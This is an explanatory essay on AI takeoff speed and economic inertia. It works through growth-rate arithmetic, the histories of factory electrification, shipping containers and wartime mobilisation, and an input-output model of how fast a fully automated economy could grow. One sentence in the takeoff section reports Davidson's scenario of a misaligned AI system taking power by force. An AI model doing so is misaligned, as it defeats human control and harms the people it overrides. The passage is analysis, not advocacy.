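# How fast advanced AI could reorganise production, and what economic inertia implies for takeoff speed

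## What does takeoff speed mean, and what is inertia in an economy?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities or effects, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by Kokotajlo in a note for the research group AI Impacts, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories don't specify whether to measure AI's abilities or its effects. AI might become able to do nearly all office work within a year while offices carry on much as before for another ten. Takeoff would then be much faster measured by what the software can do than by how offices work. Inertia is everything that makes production in offices, factories and whole economies change more slowly than technology allows.

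Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Binder's test for AGI, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), is whether an employer could give it an assignment and rely on a competent result, as with a good employee. Manual jobs also involve cognitive work. In Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a plumber does cognitive work when he looks and listens for the fault, chooses a plan and decides on each movement. Full automation requires more than AGI because machines must be able to do every task that production needs, including physical tasks. Binder expects AGI to lead to full automation, since a system that can do every remote job could also control a robot, though the robots would still have to be built.

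### What AI can do and what it changes

Davidson wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works). He separates capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in their effects on the world, such as on output, jobs or military strength. His main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish both within a year if they made them a priority. Firms need not have started this work, so AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work may be doing almost none of it when it first arrives.

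Davidson allows a year for reorganisation, so if a task would need several years of it before AI could take over, he counts AI as not yet able to do the task. His measure of AI's ability therefore already includes some of the inertia of firms.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter piece on the same research, Davidson gave about even odds that the capabilities takeoff would last less than three years. He thought the economy would need about ten years to go from actually using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, if AI stays aligned, meaning that it pursues what people want. He expected adoption to take this long because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions. He held this view weakly and said his probabilities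 were not robust.

He also saw ways that AI's effects could rise more steeply than its abilities. An AI company might keep its best systems for its own research and then release superhuman ones all at once. Or regulation might hold AI's economic effects near zero until a misaligned system took power by force.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers often measure impact takeoff by world output, or gross world product, which is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. According to Open Philanthropy, it has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. People tend to misjudge what a growth rate amounts to over time, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in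 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years takes 16.6% a year, and an economy that sustains that rate for 30 years becomes a hundred times as large.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 13 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
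| 82% | 14 months | about 8,000 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000 times |

Models of automated economies often use a continuous growth rate, which is easy to confuse with an annual one. If output grows continuously at rate *g*, it is multiplied by e^(*gt*) after *t* years, so it doubles in 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A continuous rate of 0.6 a year gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.6, or 1.16 years, about 14 months. Over a full year such an economy grows by 82% rather than 60%, because the machines it adds early in the year help make more machines before it ends.

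*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. By comparison, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Open Philanthropy illustrates the change with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a war or a depression doesn't count.

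The usual test of how suddenly growth accelerates, which a growth threshold doesn't measure, comes from a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Such a takeoff can still be fast. A four-year doubling means growth of 18.9% a year, about six times the present rate, and output could go from that to doubling annually within a few years. As the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues, "slow" here means smooth, and a smooth takeoff may well be over sooner than a jerky one.

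Kokotajlo applied Christiano's standard for a fast takeoff to history by looking for periods in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. He found none after 3000 BC. The apparent exceptions are earlier, including one around the beginnings of agriculture, and the estimates for that time are based on very little data. In Davidson's figures, each doubling from 1100 to 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before, and no doubling since 1913 has been even twice as fast as the previous one.

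The test measures only impact, so gradual progress in AI can fail it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI's share of the economy can grow quickly but from almost nothing, so that total output barely moves until AI is about to transform it. A reply to the post illustrates this with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, and the total was barely above human output alone. With a little human growth added, the economy just manages to double over those four years and passes the test. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year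 doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people do, and the economy has grown by only about half over the previous four years. It therefore fails the test, even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

Economic output also lags behind AI's abilities. Davidson warns that dangerous abilities could exist well before they show up in economic statistics, and that military strength or technology may take off at a different speed from the economy as a whole.

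### Physical, organisational and institutional inertia

Physical inertia comes from existing equipment and the time it takes to build more. Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series on how fast an automated economy could grow. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, which is about as fast as large industrial projects now get. The series estimates that robot crews working day and night might cut the usual time to between three and six months. Even then, there would be a delay, called the construction lag, between committing materials to a factory and getting useful output from it.

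Firms are slow for a different reason. Most jobs are bundles of tasks done by one person who knows the whole context, so taking away a fifth of those tasks means redesigning the job and usually the jobs around it. Davidson notes that this kind of restructuring typically takes decades. Hospitals are a debatable example of organisational inertia. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and Prospect magazine reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Inertia may not fully explain this, because the hospital may be taking more scans, or the models may be able to do only part of a radiologist's job.

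The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, and they attribute most of the delay to diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the terms with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms in general come to use the tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades.

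Laws and politics can stop a technology that works and that customers want. In 2026 the US government placed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, within days of its release. Binder attributes the controls to the model's strong hacking abilities. They were short-lived, but institutional inertia can last far longer where an occupation or industry has the votes and money to defend itself. Such inertia may well be reasonable, as when people decline to hand decisions to a system they have no good way to check.

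### Delay or limit

Inertia can delay fast growth or limit it. A delay moves the start of fast growth without changing its pace, while a limit lowers the pace or the level that output finally reaches. An economy that could double every year from today would, if delayed by three years, double seven times in ten years and reach 128 times its present size. If a limit halved its growth rate instead, it would start growing at once but double only every two years, reaching 32 times its present size after ten years. The limited economy would be larger than the delayed one for the first six years, then fall further and further behind. An observer could therefore badly misjudge from early figures whether inertia was delaying growth or limiting it.

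In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold unless the stock of machines and buildings grows or technology improves. This is because production still needs physical inputs, such as the materials for a house, however well people plan the work.

Some delays limit how fast an economy can grow because they recur. In a fully automated economy, each generation of factories has to wait for its buildings before it can help make the next. Two calculations suggest that this limit is mild. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy that reinvests everything and runs its plants around the clock. Without any lag, that economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year. A one-year lag for structures lowers the rate to 0.60 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 14. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that spreading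 investment over a few years lowered the growth rate in their model only slightly.

Binder treats diffusion purely as a delay. That seems right if firms have to reorganise only once. If every new generation of AI required firms to reorganise again, the lag would recur, as construction does, and would lower the growth rate too.

A weak link is a task that holds down total output because other tasks cannot replace it. It limits output while it still needs people, but if machines later master it, it will only have delayed growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks, which puts off the large gains.

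### The range of forecasts

Economic growth today shows little sign of an AI takeoff. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, forecasters expected the US economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and by 1.9 to 2.5% in 2027. Moll and Imas, who think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, regard 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast this with higher figures from Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, who has spoken of 10–15%, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for annual doublings in the 2030s. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century. These estimates differ partly because they answer different questions.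 Binder calculates that physical output could double roughly every year once full automation exists, while Moll and Imas estimate how fast measured GDP will grow by a certain date. Both could be right if full automation, or the building that has to follow it, takes longer than 15 years.

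## How fast has production been reorganised before?

American manufacturers first ran machines from electric motors in 1883, but it took until about 1919 for motors to provide half of their factories' power capacity. Between 1939 and 1944, the United States increased its yearly output of military aircraft more than fortyfold. In both cases most of the technology already worked and industry had to reorganise to use it, so how long reorganisation takes seems to depend heavily on circumstances.

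### Electric motors in American factories

Economists who expect slow returns from AI often cite the electrification of factories. The comparison goes back to *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990). In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economist Robert Solow had said much the same about computers in 1987.

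The energy analyst Warren Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the figures by decade.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Steam engines driving machinery directly (million horsepower) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 4.6 |
| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 |
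| 1939 | 86% | 4.2 |

Steam capacity grew by half between 1899 and 1909, so manufacturers were still adding steam power a quarter of a century after the first electric motor in a factory.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), all the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

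The first manufacturers to buy large motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Manufacturers gained little from this because fuel or purchased electricity was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Some factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25% but lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

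Much larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move loads through the space that belts used to fill. Operators could adjust their machines' speed more easily. Manufacturers commonly reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Those reports reached engineering meetings around 1901, where people may well have been more willing to describe successes than failures. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

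Unit drive also made it practical to put a factory on one floor, with materials moving in a line from machine to machine. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that such buildings were cheaper because their walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. To get all of these benefits, an owner had to build a new factory, because putting motors into an old one provided only some of them.

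According to David and Wright, adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because the old factories were still too useful to replace. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $80 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $70 but would need to earn another $20 to pay for the building and machinery. The owner does better to keep the old factory until it wears out, but someone starting from nothing would choose the electric design because they have to pay for a building either way. One shoe factory in Maine was still using long shafts in 1962.

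Other industries had to change as well. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. The electricity supply was another obstacle. Devine found that in 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Ten years later, 57% ran on purchased electricity, after utilities had adopted steam turbines and merged small local systems into large ones. Electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914–1917, partly because states had replaced town governments as the utilities' regulators.

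The productivity gains then came quickly. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Devine gives separate figures for output, capital and labour. From 1909 to 1919 output rose by 41%, while manufacturers used 71% more capital and 25% more hours of work. From 1919 to 1929 output rose by 64% with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours.

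Electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this change in the labour market. But they also find that the industries that electrified most had the largest gains in output per unit of capital, and that productivity accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the groups shared a cause.

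The earlier change from water power to steam needed no such rebuilding, because a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel. The delay seems to depend less on how new the technology is than on how much around it has to change. AI that takes over one step of an existing job resembles the motor in the Taftville basement, and a small early effect on output would be weak evidence of what a redesigned firm could do with it.

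### Investment that the accounts miss

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics economists use to look for it. A firm that adopts a new technology has to train people, redesign procedures and write or adapt software. These investments take money and working time, but the national accounts miss much of what they produce. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how this affects measured productivity.

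In the standard method, productivity growth is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth of labour) − (capital's share × growth of capital)

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a week, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units while recorded inputs stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The accounts don't record the better way of working that the ten have produced. If the same 100 people then make 120 units a week, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the year of hidden investment. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity is negative at first and later positive, roughly in the shape of a J.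 It disappears once the hidden investment and the stock it has built up settle at steady levels.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate investment that nobody records. If a firm's market value tends to rise by $3 million when it buys $1 million of computers, they attribute the other $2 million to the accompanying training and redesign, and to the cost of installing the computers. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly. Monopoly profits or a bubble in technology shares could be mistaken for unrecorded investment.

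With this correction, mostly for software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), keeps the 15.9% figure. These estimates imply that the official accounts understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. That is a large error when measured growth is 1 or 2% a year, but it is far too small to hide explosive growth. AI accounted for little of the gap at the time, although its effect was increasing.

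Only part of the dip is measurement error. The ten employees did stop making goods for a year, and customers had less to buy. If firms everywhere redesigned themselves around AI at once, output of ordinary goods and services could fall for a time, even if the investment later brought large returns. Measured productivity would also fall if the technology didn't work, so an observer can't tell from the dip alone whether a J-curve is under way or the technology has failed.

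### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest data on delays, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention (a 2008 draft of the paper put it at 47). Countries adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, used the same approach on 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years, which has also shortened over time.

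A country may have a few telephones for decades before most people own one, so the date of first use doesn't show how widely a technology is used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore separates when a technology arrives from how intensively a country then uses it. On a graph of use over time, later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. Barriers to adoption, or policies that distort an industry, can keep use low long after the technology has arrived. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* reports that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

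Countries catch up with one another in how much they use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the gap closes by 4% a year on average, which halves it in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed after 1925 as for earlier ones.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. It gives a poor country that waited a century the same weight as the United States, and it measures how long inventions took to reach a country rather than how long a leading economy needed to reorganise. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model soon after its release, so the delay before a technology arrives may almost vanish, while intensive use could still take years. World output could also accelerate sharply if a few large economies reorganised early, even if the average country had not.

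### Shipping containers

The shipping container was a simple invention, but using it required many people to change how they worked. Before it, dockers loaded a typical cargo ship by hand, piece by piece. One voyage from Brooklyn to Germany in 1954 carried nearly 195,000 separate items. In April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck-sized boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the *Ideal X*. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) puts the cost of loading loose cargo that year at $5.83 a ton, against about 16 cents on the *Ideal X*.

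The shipping industry changed slowly even though containers cut the cost of loading by 97%. McLean's company used 35-foot boxes and its rival Matson used 24-foot ones, and neither size fitted well into the other company's ships. International committees agreed on standard lengths and corner fittings during the 1960s. Ports also needed large cranes and open land for stacking boxes, which the old piers of Manhattan and central London lacked. Much of the trade moved to places that had the land, such as Newark and Elizabeth in New Jersey and Felixstowe in England, and London closed its upstream docks between 1967 and 1981.

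Dockers stood to lose most of their work, and they could halt shipping. On the American west coast, their union agreed in 1960 to give up restrictive work rules in return for about $5 million a year from employers, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. New York's dockers won a guaranteed annual income in the mid-1960s. At Tilbury, London's new container port, a union ban kept most container traffic away for about two years from 1968.

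The railways came last. American regulators had long limited how railways and truckers could set prices, but a 1980 law let railways sign private contracts with their customers. Regular trains carrying containers stacked two high followed in 1984, 28 years after the *Ideal X* sailed. By then container ports had spread to most of the trading world, mainly after the first regular transatlantic service began in 1966.

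A factory owner could electrify alone once power and suitable machines were on sale, but a shipping line gained little from containers until ports had cranes and inland carriers would take the boxes. The US military solved this problem in Vietnam, where ordinary cargo had jammed the ports. In 1967 it hired McLean's company to run the whole transport chain, and the company built its own terminal at Cam Ranh Bay. The same difficulty may arise with AI where its benefit depends on many organisations changing together, as when a hospital, an insurer and a regulator must all accept the same automated decision. AI could draft a common standard in hours, but the parties would still have to prefer it to their own.

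### Wartime production

Industry can reorganise much faster in wartime, when a government puts one goal ahead of nearly everything else. US output of military aircraft rose as follows.

| Year | Military aircraft built | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.7 |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 |

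The count understates the last increase, because factories were by then building fewer trainers and more heavy bombers. It also makes the expansion look more sudden than it was. American aircraft factories had begun expanding to fill British and French orders before the United States entered the war, and in May 1940, a year and a half before Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year.

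American car makers built more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian production in February 1942, and the industry went on to supply about a fifth of the country's war material by value, including tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Calling this "conversion" is slightly misleading. Many of the machines in a car plant could do only one job on one part, so companies stored them and brought in new ones. Much of the aircraft work took place in new government-funded buildings. Managers, suppliers and skilled workers moved to war production more readily than the equipment did.

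When Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941, it knew mass production but had never built a bomber. It planned to finish one B-24 every hour. The first bombers left the line in September 1942, but the plant completed only 56 that year. Ford had ordered hard steel dies, the moulds that press metal into shape, as it would for a car, and these were expensive to alter each time the air force changed the design. Workers also left almost as fast as Ford could train them, partly because there was little housing nearby. Willow Run reached roughly the planned rate in 1944, producing more than 400 bombers a month. This took three years from the start of construction, in wartime and with a design that had already flown.

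Shipyards improved faster. The first Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, was delivered at the end of 1941, about 240 days after its keel was laid. By 1943 the average was about 40 days. Yards welded large sections separately and then joined them, so many crews could work on one ship at once. (One yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* in under five days in November 1942, but as a publicity exercise that took extensive preparation.) Economists long treated these ships as the classic example of learning by doing. Peter Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), showed that much of the apparent learning came from additional equipment and some from lower quality. Many hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

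To save its industry from the German advance, the Soviet Union moved 1,523 industrial enterprises east by rail between July and November 1941, by the official count, along with millions of people. Some plants resumed work within weeks, a few before their buildings had roofs. Others moved into existing factories, such as the tractor works at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, which took in tank makers from Leningrad and Kharkov. Monthly aircraft output fell by about three-quarters between September and November, but the country built about 25,000 aircraft in 1942, up from fewer than 16,000 in 1941.

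Several conditions helped American firms move this quickly. The government promised to buy whatever they made, often at cost plus a fee, so owners didn't have to worry about whether a new factory would pay for itself. From 1943 officials also allotted steel, copper and aluminium directly to war programmes. The country also had plenty of unused capacity. By the usual measure, unemployment fell from 17% in 1939 to about 1% in 1944, and many factories had been running a single shift.

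Using known designs also sped up production. The Liberty ship was based on a British cargo steamer and used an old type of engine because modern turbines were scarce. New products took years even in wartime. The B-29 bomber, a new design, flew its first combat mission in June 1944, nearly four years after its prototypes were ordered in 1940, though few programmes had more money or higher priority.

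The aircraft figures are also weak evidence of how fast a whole economy can grow, because one industry can triple its output by drawing workers and metal from the rest. According to the official accounts, US gross domestic product grew by 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, and by about 90% between 1939 and 1944. That is nearly a doubling in five years, but still well below the 30% a year that counts as explosive. The accounts may also overstate the growth. The economic historian Robert Higgs has objected that they value weapons at prices set by the government, which are a poor measure of what the weapons were worth to anyone. Some of the growth also came from putting unemployed people to work, which cannot continue once they have jobs.

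Reorganising production this quickly caused hardship and disruption. Americans went without new cars for more than three years and had to ration petrol, sugar and meat. In a 2022 book on the mobilisation, the economic historian Alexander Field argues that manufacturing as a whole became less productive during the war because of shortages, hoarding and the upheaval of making unfamiliar goods. He also argues that much of what firms learned was of little use afterwards. The hardship was far worse in the Soviet Union, where many civilians went hungry and leaving a job in a war factory without permission became a crime comparable to desertion. Mark Harrison estimates that total Soviet output in 1942 was about a third below its 1940 level, even as arms production rose.

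### What AI could have speeded up

None of these earlier technologies could help with its own introduction. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but AI that does an engineer's work could. Because skilled people were scarce in all of these cases, this ability is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than the historical record suggests.

At Willow Run, Ford's engineers had to break a bomber into thousands of parts, design the tools to make each one, and redo much of that work whenever the air force changed the aircraft. Abundant AI engineers could have shortened this work considerably, and perhaps tested the assembly sequence in simulation first. But somebody would still have had to cut the new dies from steel. The plant employed more than 40,000 people at its peak, and AI without robots would not have replaced most of them or built the housing they needed.

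A shortage of knowledge probably explains only a small part of the delay in electrification. By 1901 engineers were publicly discussing most of the advantages of unit drive, almost three decades before motors reached 78% of capacity. A rough trial of free expertise began in 1905, when the Detroit Edison Company started lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation without charge. Devine reports that utilities such as this one had more success with firms that were building new factories than with firms that already generated their own electricity. Free engineering help could show owners how to use motors, but it didn't make it worthwhile to abandon equipment that still ran.

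Two things could make old equipment less of an obstacle to AI. One is a larger gain from replacing it. In the earlier example, the owner kept a factory that cost $80 a unit to run because the full cost of a new one was $90 a unit. If AI and robots cut that full cost to $60, keeping the old factory would cost the owner an extra $20 a unit, and competitors would build new factories if the owner did not. The gains of 20 or 30% that manufacturers reported from unit drive may have been too small to justify scrapping a working plant.

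The other is growth. If the stock of factories and machines grows by 3% a year and nobody scraps anything, equipment from before the change still makes up 74% of the total after ten years. At 30% a year, it makes up 7%. So old equipment holds back a slowly growing economy for decades but soon becomes a small share of the stock in a fast-growing one. This helps only after fast growth has begun. Until then, new factories have to be built with what the existing ones produce.

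Managers are a harder case than engineers. AI could probably have planned the wartime allocation of steel better than the officials in Washington did, and it could have tracked the freight wagons of the Soviet evacuation. But the officials' power to stop car production came from the law and public support for the war. In peacetime, a company that wants to reorganise has to persuade its customers and staff. If it can't, the change has to wait until a competitor replaces it.

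## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

American output grew as fast as it did in the Second World War partly because millions of unemployed people were available to fill new jobs. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would never run out of them. Binder estimates that such an economy could double its physical output roughly every year, assuming it keeps making everything the way American industry did in 2017.

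### Why labour limits growth now

A country can double its number of factories within a few years, but not the number of workers needed to staff them. Binder says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. With the same number of people, each additional machine would add less output than the one before. Output per person therefore grows mainly through better technology.

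Factories can make robots and computer chips, so an automated economy can add workers as fast as it adds machines. If it doubles both, along with its mines, power stations and buildings, it doubles its output without any new ideas. The workers would also be cheap. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

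The whole economy would still take much longer than six weeks to double, because robots need factories, machines, steel and electricity to work. Growth depends on how long the entire industrial system takes to reproduce itself, and robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

### Calculating the maximum growth rate

The maximum growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. The theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains how to solve his model for the growth rate and the corresponding production mix, prices and interest rate. Vienneau's *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (2014) applies the theory to an economy with zero wages in which robots make robots. Growth still has a finite maximum there, because goods are needed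 to make other goods.

Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, quantifies this theory. He starts with the US input-output table for 2017, which gives the amount of each good that each of 398 industries uses up per dollar of output. He then adds the buildings and machines that each industry must have in place to produce a dollar of output a year. These total about $27 trillion of private capital, plus $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants. Finally, he subtracts what wears out each year, typically 10–20% of equipment and 2–4% of buildings.

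A made-up economy with two industries shows how these figures combine. One makes materials, such as steel and electricity, and the other makes equipment, which here includes machines, buildings and robots.

| To make $100 a year of | Materials used up | Equipment that must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $40 | $50 |
| Materials | $20 | $100 |

Suppose also that a fifth of all equipment wears out each year. To make $100 of equipment a year, this economy needs $40 of materials. The materials industry uses up a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 to have $40 left over. It needs $50 of equipment to do this, and the equipment industry needs another $50. So $100 of equipment makes $100 of new equipment a year. Of that, $20 replaces what has worn out and $80 adds to the stock. The economy grows at a continuous rate of 80% a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

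If people consumed $80 of the $100, the other $20 would only replace worn-out equipment and the economy would not grow at all, which is close to how rich countries live now. Running the plants for twice as many hours would raise growth, because $50 of equipment could then make $100 a year. If equipment wears out with age rather than use, $90 would be left for growth, and the growth rate would be 90/50, or 180% a year.

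With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes the material-balance equation:

x = Ax + Dx + Bẋ + c

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output, and ẋ is how fast each output is rising. Ax is what industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, Bẋ is the new capital they need in order to expand, and c is what people consume. To find the maximum growth rate, set c to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g, so that ẋ = gx. The equation becomes

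(I − A − D)x = gBx

where Ix is simply x. The left side is what remains after inputs and replacement, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. In the two-industry economy, the equipment line of this equation reads 80 = g × 100. For a whole economy, a computer finds the one rate that works without any industry having a negative output.

The dollars in this calculation represent physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel. Binder doesn't convert the result into GDP, because prices would change enormously once machines made everything. Physical output could therefore double each year without measured GDP doubling.

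### Binder's results

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one assumption at a time, so each row of this table includes the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants used as now | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week | Doubling time at emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 10.5 months |
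| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Ordinary saving | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Emergency utilisation means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between this level and every hour of the week. The assumption about operating hours matters more than most of the others because longer hours reduce the capital needed for each unit of output.

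Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, and making both ten times as expensive lowers it to 0.46. But the cost of computing is uncertain by much more than a factor of ten. Binder assumes that a server installation costing $425,000 can replace about 130 workers, based on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, each installation would replace little more than one worker. He expects any such problem to be short-lived, since the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

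### Mines and energy

A fast-growing economy would use up the best mineral deposits first, and then need more equipment for every tonne it extracts. Copper is probably the bulk metal with the tightest supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much again as people have ever mined. The average ore grade has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy twice today's size would mine ore of about 0.37% copper and need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, while one ten times today's size would mine ore of about 0.15% and need 3.3 times as much.

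In ore with less than roughly 0.1% copper, the metal is bound up inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses before ore grades fall that low, though the cables would be thicker. Iron is plentiful. Binder estimates that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 overall, because mining is a small part of the economy.

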